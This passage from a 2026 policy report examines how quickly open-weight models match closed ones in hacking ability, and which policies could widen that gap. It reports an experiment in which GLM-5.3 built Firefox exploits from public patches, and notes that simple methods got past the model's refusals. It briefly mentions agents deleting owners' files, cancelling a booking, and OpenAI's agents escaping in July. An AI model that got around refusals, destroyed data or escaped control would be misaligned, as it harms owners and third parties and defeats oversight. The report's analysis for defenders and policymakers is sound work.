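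OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more of its effort into repairs. Its open-source arm pays security engineers to check each finding, remove duplicates and write patches for the maintainers to approve. The security firm Trail of Bits does much of this work, and its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports early results of 64 proposed changes to open-source projects, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. Some of those changes added tests and other tools instead of fixing flaws, so the acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12 per cent. It still suggests that maintainers can act much faster on a finished patch than on a report.

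Companies fixing their own code move even faster. Between March and late June, users of OpenAI's Codex Security marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. Anthropic's similar product helped its business customers patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Many of these findings may be trivial, but the companies could apply fixes without waiting for a volunteer.

Flaws that affect much of the internet need more coordination. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how maintainers, researchers and security companies spent two months responding to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. They took that long partly so that protections would be ready before they announced the flaws. Two months is less than half of the 143-day buffer, but the response covered only one piece of software, and a large coalition worked on it.

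Researchers usually give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing its details, which would have used up most of the buffer. For any flaw reported after May 30, that deadline fell after GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will shorten the company's own deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, but only for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, almost nine months after Glasswing began.

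### When the fix gives the flaw away

A patch protects only people who have installed it. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and attackers can study the correction to learn what was wrong. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI study, tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. The model had up to 48 hours for each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. It worked in an offline test environment and could use only information that was public when each version came out. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

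GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Including preparation, the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 per version. They spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They told Mozilla about a separate flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

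Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Epoch's experiment shows that a model anyone can download can now do it too. Neither Z.ai nor any other company serving the model blocked the researchers, and their requests triggered no refusals.

This result means defenders can't prepare just by clearing a list of old flaws before the buffer ends, because each new fix starts another days-long race against attackers. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If developers publish a fix at a random point in the week and include it in the next release, it ships three and a half days later on average, and users then have to install it. GLM-5.3 needed two days at most. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until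 they are ready to ship and then release them faster.

The patch gap also makes Glasswing's results harder to interpret. When a maintainer publicly fixes a flaw in open-source software, the fix protects users who install it, but it also gives attackers a clue about how to exploit the flaw against users who haven't updated. Anthropic notes that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many people have installed the patches.

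### Preparing for careless agents

Better-patched software helps against any agent that probes strangers' systems, whether its owner is a criminal or just careless. But it would not have prevented most of the accidents described earlier. The gym's booking system had the sort of flaw that can go unnoticed at a small business because no one scans its code, and the agents that deleted files did so without exploiting a flaw.

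*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. For carelessly used agents, this means limiting the damage they can do by accident, making their mistakes reversible, and giving owners a reason to pay attention.

Permission standards could have agent software start with narrow permissions, keep a copy of anything it deletes, and stop at a spending limit by default. One project could release these defaults in an ordinary update within weeks. Getting every project to adopt them would take much longer, and owners could still switch them off.

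Recovery procedures are probably the quickest protection for owners, who can spend an afternoon setting up a backup that the agent has no permission to access. Strangers are harder to protect. The gym agent could not restore the place it had cancelled, so businesses would also need systems that can undo a transaction made by somebody else's agent.

Liability rules would make owners or software makers pay for damage that agents do to other people. In many countries a victim can already sue an owner for negligence, but has to find out who the owner is and show that they were careless. A rule that made owners liable for whatever their agents did would remove the need to show carelessness, but victims would still have to identify the owner.

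Insurance could pay victims when the owner can't, and insurers could require backups or human approval as a condition of cover. To set a price, insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, but nobody has counted how many agents run without an accident. Insurers would also have no influence over hobbyists who never buy a policy.

The table compares how long similar changes have taken.

| Change | Example | Time taken |
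|---|---|---|
| Insurance terms | In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023 | Seven and a half months, then up to a year for existing annual policies to expire |
| Permission standards | Android began asking users to approve sensitive permissions while an app was running in October 2015; Google's app store made app updates support this from November 2018 | About three years |
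| Identity rules | The US Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers of computing companies in January 2024 | Not final a year later |
| Liability law | The European Commission proposed extending product liability to software in September 2022; the new rules cover products reaching the market after December 9, 2026 | More than four years |

All of these changes took longer than a lag of 4 to 7 months. The examples are few and varied, and governments can act faster in an emergency. But if a new liability law takes 50 months and the lag is six months, lawmakers have to start 44 months before the frontier crosses the danger threshold. ChaosGPT was an early warning about careless users in the spring of 2023. A law that took 50 months from then would arrive in the summer of 2027, about a year after GLM-5.3.

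The European rules would also leave a large gap. They make manufacturers liable, not users, and exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could include agent software that volunteers give away.

A few months is long enough only for changes that one company or owner can make alone, such as safer default settings, spending limits and backups. These changes help only people who accept the defaults.

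### Open weights in defenders' hands

Some people argue that publishing weights helps defenders as well as attackers, so the end of the buffer is less dangerous than it looks. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability*.

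Open-weight models have advantages for this work. A company under attack can use one to analyse its own logs without sending them to an outside provider, and without worrying that the model will refuse or that the provider will suspend its account. During the 143 days, a defender outside Glasswing benefited from Mythos Preview only through patches that others made. That defender could start preparing with a model of this strength only when one became public, which was also when attackers got it.

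Closed developers can address this by approving more defenders for access. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme to create three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*). OpenAI offers vetted security teams models that refuse fewer requests. Wider access would give more organisations a head start, though a small hospital or town council may have nobody with the time or training to use it.

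Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The figures on repairs support his argument. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check, approve and install the fixes, and free models don't give volunteer-run software projects more people to do that work.

Hugging Face also has advantages that most defenders lack. It employs engineers who know how to run large models, and it can change its own code the same day. A hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote. A downloaded model might find a flaw in the program that controls a scanner, but the hospital would still have to wait for the manufacturer's fix, check that it works with the other equipment, and find a time when the scanner can be out of use. In the meantime, an attacker with the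 same model could find the flaw too and use it against any hospital that hasn't installed the fix.

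## Which policies would preserve or widen the gap, and what would they cost?

Policies that slow open-weight developers would widen the gap most, but they are hard to enforce because most of the leading developers are in China and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. Slowing only the closed laboratories would shrink the gap, and cutting users off from closed models pushes some towards open-weight ones. In late 2026 the main American review system for new models did not cover open-weight models, and both American and Chinese policy encouraged their release.

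### Which date a policy moves

A policy can change when closed models cross the danger threshold (T), when open-weight models cross it (T + L), or both. In an invented example, the best closed models are 12 points below the threshold, open-weight models are 24 points below it, and both normally gain 2 points a month.

| Policy | Closed models cross after | Open-weight models cross after | Time between |
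|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Open-weight developers slow to half speed | 6 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| Closed laboratories slow to half speed | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| Both slow to half speed | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Closed laboratories double their speed | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months |

If only the closed laboratories change speed, reckless users still get a dangerous open-weight model after 12 months. The change affects only how long defenders have a closed model of that strength beforehand. But open-weight developers borrow ideas from closed models and train on their answers, so slowing the closed laboratories would probably slow open-weight development somewhat too.

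### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has changed the rules several times. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for strict controls in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He says China can make few advanced chips itself, so its developers need American hardware to build models more powerful than American ones. His main aim is to keep authoritarian governments from gaining a military lead. Slower open-weight releases are a side benefit, because the controls also make it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

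Some evidence suggests that a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, and reports that each increase brought predictable gains. If that is right, a shortage of chips would limit even a developer that was only improving an existing model.

But Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at release, despite the chip controls, while Amazon, which faces no such controls, released Ergo 175 days behind. Chips are evidently only one of several causes of the lag, and nobody can observe how short it would have been without the controls. Amodei himself says that smuggling is rampant and that distillation partly makes up for missing chips.

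Chip controls also do nothing about models that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can reduce these risks only if they target the right chokepoints. Controls on the weights themselves have been less popular. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

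The controls cost American chip companies sales and give China more reason to develop its own chips. They may also make cooperation with China harder. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who calls it contradictory for Amodei to seek China's cooperation on slowing AI while trying to hold the country back. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the tension is real, because Amodei wants safety tests for open-weight models everywhere and accepts that these would need China's agreement.

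### Holding back the weights

A developer can give selected defenders access to a finished model before publishing its weights. Each day of delay adds a day to the lag, provided nobody else publishes an equally capable model first. If a developer plans to wait six months but a rival publishes an equivalent model after two, the delay adds only two months to the lag.

Z.ai tried this on a small scale in August 2026, when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The company used the time to finish security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified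 such a delay on safety grounds before.

The delay lengthened the buffer after Claude Mythos Preview from about 129 days to 143. At the rate open-source maintainers were working through Anthropic's reports, the extra two weeks allowed for only roughly 52 more fixes. Z.ai claimed its own models had found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios.

The stronger safeguards had less effect. Z.ai can screen and monitor requests only on its own service, and it acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. Simple methods then got past the model's refusals in most of Anthropic's simulations. A two-week delay in publishing weights is also not unusual for commercial reasons. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on its own service 12 days before publishing the weights.

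A stricter version would make release depend on the test results. Amodei proposes mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before anyone releases a sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models, because a closed provider can still fix or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

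Open-weight models would also need harder tests than closed ones. Somebody will strip out an open-weight model's safeguards, so testers would have to remove them too, whereas a closed model needs to be safe only in the form its provider serves. The extra testing takes time and money, which would burden smaller developers most.

### Removing hacking material from training

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

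Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the other training had added to the score. Anyone who moved from Kimi K3 to the filtered K3.1 Pro still got a model that was much better at hacking. A patient user could recover some of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, two tries at each task would raise the filtered model's success rate to 96 per cent, although repeated attempts usually help less than that.

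Filtering is less suited to hacking than to specialised biology, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find the cause of a crash in a large program has already learned much of what it needs to exploit the crash.

Moonshot also started from an existing model, so filtering the later training presumably did not remove whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Someone with enough computing power could add the missing material back.

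The measure still has advantages. It needs no law, it stays in place after the model is downloaded, and unlike a refusal, it can't be undone with a cleverly worded prompt. It also takes some ability away from defenders, who use the same skills to test their own systems. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced the reduction itself, so a Chinese developer evidently saw some benefit in advertising a less dangerous model. The main difficulty is that customers who want a model with hacking skills can choose GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained to have them.

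### Slowing the closed frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow the most advanced work. His outline includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside laboratories. To limit speed, it adds a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor, and a government power to block risky training.

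On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Both proposals would affect the leaders first. An open-weight developer several months behind wouldn't be near the limit, so it could continue at full speed while the closed laboratories waited. If the closed laboratories waited at one of Altman and Brockman's limits for four months, and open-weight models were four months behind, the open-weight models would reach that limit just as the closed ones moved past it.

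Amodei's waiting period would have a smaller effect. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next closed model by the same amount, and open-weight developers didn't slow down, the 4-to-7-month lag in hacking would shrink by 29 to 75 per cent.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well. In a September essay quoted by Global Times, he predicted that export controls and related measures would slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". The gap would then grow only if China slowed more than the United States. Chip controls take time to affect new models, whereas a waiting period affects the next one, so the gap could shrink at first even if the plan eventually worked.

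Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that an American slowdown would help Chinese developers catch up. China's agreement to the plan would remove this objection, but Trump has been inconsistent about working with China. In early October he turned down cooperation on AI safety while announcing a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In November he said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details.

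A slowdown confined to closed laboratories could be worthwhile even though it would shrink the lag. In the table, it postpones the first dangerous model from month 6 to month 12, and reckless users get theirs no sooner. It would also reduce the risk of accidents inside laboratories, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Defenders who prepare using forecasts would lose little, but those who wait for a closed model to demonstrate the danger would have no warning, because an open-weight model could do the same thing immediately.

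The opposite policy, faster closed progress, would lengthen the lag but is hard to recommend as a safety measure. In the table, it adds three months between the two crossings only by bringing the first crossing forward. Many careless users already run closed models, so they would have dangerous agents sooner. Better closed models would also give distillers better material to copy.

### Cutting people off from closed models

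On June 12, 2026, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The government issued the order as export controls, citing national security (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026).

The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to establish each customer's nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

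Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models like Claude Opus 4.8, and that the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's two models. For agentic work, users who had lost access to Fable 5 therefore had little to gain from choosing an older Claude model over GLM-5.2, which was free. The order had temporarily removed much of the lag for Anthropic's customers.

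The number of them who switched is unknown. Closed American models' share of OpenClaw's recorded traffic fell sharply after May, but the order probably doesn't explain much of the drop. It covered only two models, and both were back on sale well before the later figures. The price of running an agent all day seems a more important reason.

Hugging Face is a clearer example. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents because safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests. If a respected company can't use closed models to investigate a break-in, some less careful users with legitimate tasks will also turn to open-weight models. Once they have set one up, they may keep using it.

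Wider access to closed models has the opposite effect. It keeps people on services that a provider can monitor, but also gives them stronger agents. In the earlier invented example, the frontier agent's expected damage per task was about 13 times that of the weaker one. On those figures, moving a careless user to the frontier agent reduces expected damage only if the provider prevents more than 92.5 per cent of the damage that agent would otherwise do. No published evidence suggests that providers can do this for careless users.

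Restricting access to a frontier model makes most sense when the model is far ahead of anything people can download, and less sense as open-weight models catch up. If the frontier agent would do only twice as much damage as the open-weight one, the provider would need to prevent just over half of that damage for wider access to be less harmful than restriction. Giving vetted defenders early access while keeping the model from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, provides some of the benefit of wider access without giving careless users the model.

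### American policy on open weights

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Tom's Hardware reports that developers who opt in give agencies access for 30 days, that the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify, and that the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing.

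The framework that officials showed to companies on August 4 does not cover open-weight models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed, among the most capable available, and a risk to national security, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports, however, that open-weight models could face review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability.

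The White House hasn't published the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system and said it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

A review that applies only to closed models tends to shorten the public lag. If it had delayed a closed model's release by 30 days and open-weight developers had not changed their schedules, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 34 days behind at release instead of 64. During the review, the laboratory must limit its employees' access to the model, which could slow work on the next one. Selected partners may get the model early, though, so defenders need not lose their head start.

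In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights, but not a Chinese one.

The US government has mostly treated Chinese open-weight models as a commercial and security problem. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. It was relying on defences against distillation, bans on government purchases, and competition from American models.

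A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee compares the spread of Chinese open-weight models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and tracking where companies use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the companies examined. They used the models for tasks such as customer assistance, which have little to do with reckless agents on spare computers.

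Building an American alternative to Chinese open models could shorten the lag. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) goes further, proposing legal protection for American companies that publish weights. American developers have easier access to chips, so if they competed seriously, they might release stronger open-weight models than Chinese developers do.

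Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* for a safety-first version of this policy, in which the government makes safer open-weight models a national priority. Better default behaviour would help with careless users, but much less with criminals, who can remove safeguards or keep using the Chinese models.

### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight models, but developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply some of the technical documentation that others must provide. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce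 these duties since August 2026.

Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training data. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its much smaller V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, and the Commission can fine them or order a model off the market. Such an order could stop European hosts from selling the model but couldn't delete the copies on people's computers, so the duty to test before release matters more than the power to withdraw a model afterwards. That duty would help only if the developer took it seriously or had enough business in Europe to fear a fine.

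China regulates AI services more than the publication of weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China and require a security assessment for those that could influence public opinion. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. Xi has backed open weights while stressing human control over AI.

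The House committees consider open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, supported by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, the Chinese government is unlikely to order a general halt to releases. The committees also find that Chinese companies have begun to earn money from the models' popularity. This could lengthen the lag, because a developer that sells access to its best model has a reason to delay publishing the weights or to withhold them.

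### The case for openness

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company not to sign.

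The most obvious benefit of open-weight models is competition. They limit what closed providers can charge and give customers an alternative if a provider raises prices or closes their account. Restrictions would protect the companies that already lead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, is among the critics who warn that such rules could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The signatories have interests too, since NVIDIA sells the chips that open-weight models run on.

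Researchers also need models they can modify and inspect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A policy that kept the weights of such models private would also make their dangers harder to study. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without any provider's filters, which outsiders can rarely do with Claude or GPT.

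Privacy matters most to organisations that handle other people's confidential information, such as hospitals. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya cites sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate uses of open models. It argues that regulation should depend on a model's capability and risk, and on controls that officials can enforce, rather than on openness alone.

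Supporters of open weights also worry about concentrated power. If the strongest models exist only on the servers of a few companies, those companies and the governments over them decide who may use them. Under the June order, customers around the world quickly lost access to two models because of one government's decision. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 faced no such risk. Because no one can revoke downloaded weights, users are protected from an unfair ban, but a reckless user can't be cut off either.

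Amodei agrees with much of the companies' letter and calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He disputes its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He would settle the question by testing each model. Testing seems a better basis for policy than a general rule for or against openness, because the benefits of competition and privacy don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models immediately.

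Any restriction would be hard to enforce. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open-weight models partly because people who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Many incautious users are not such businesses either. A ban would stop DoorDash from using a Chinese model, but a hobbyist could still download one from a Chinese website or keep an existing copy. It would have more effect on people who depend on American hosts, though some of them would move to hosts abroad.
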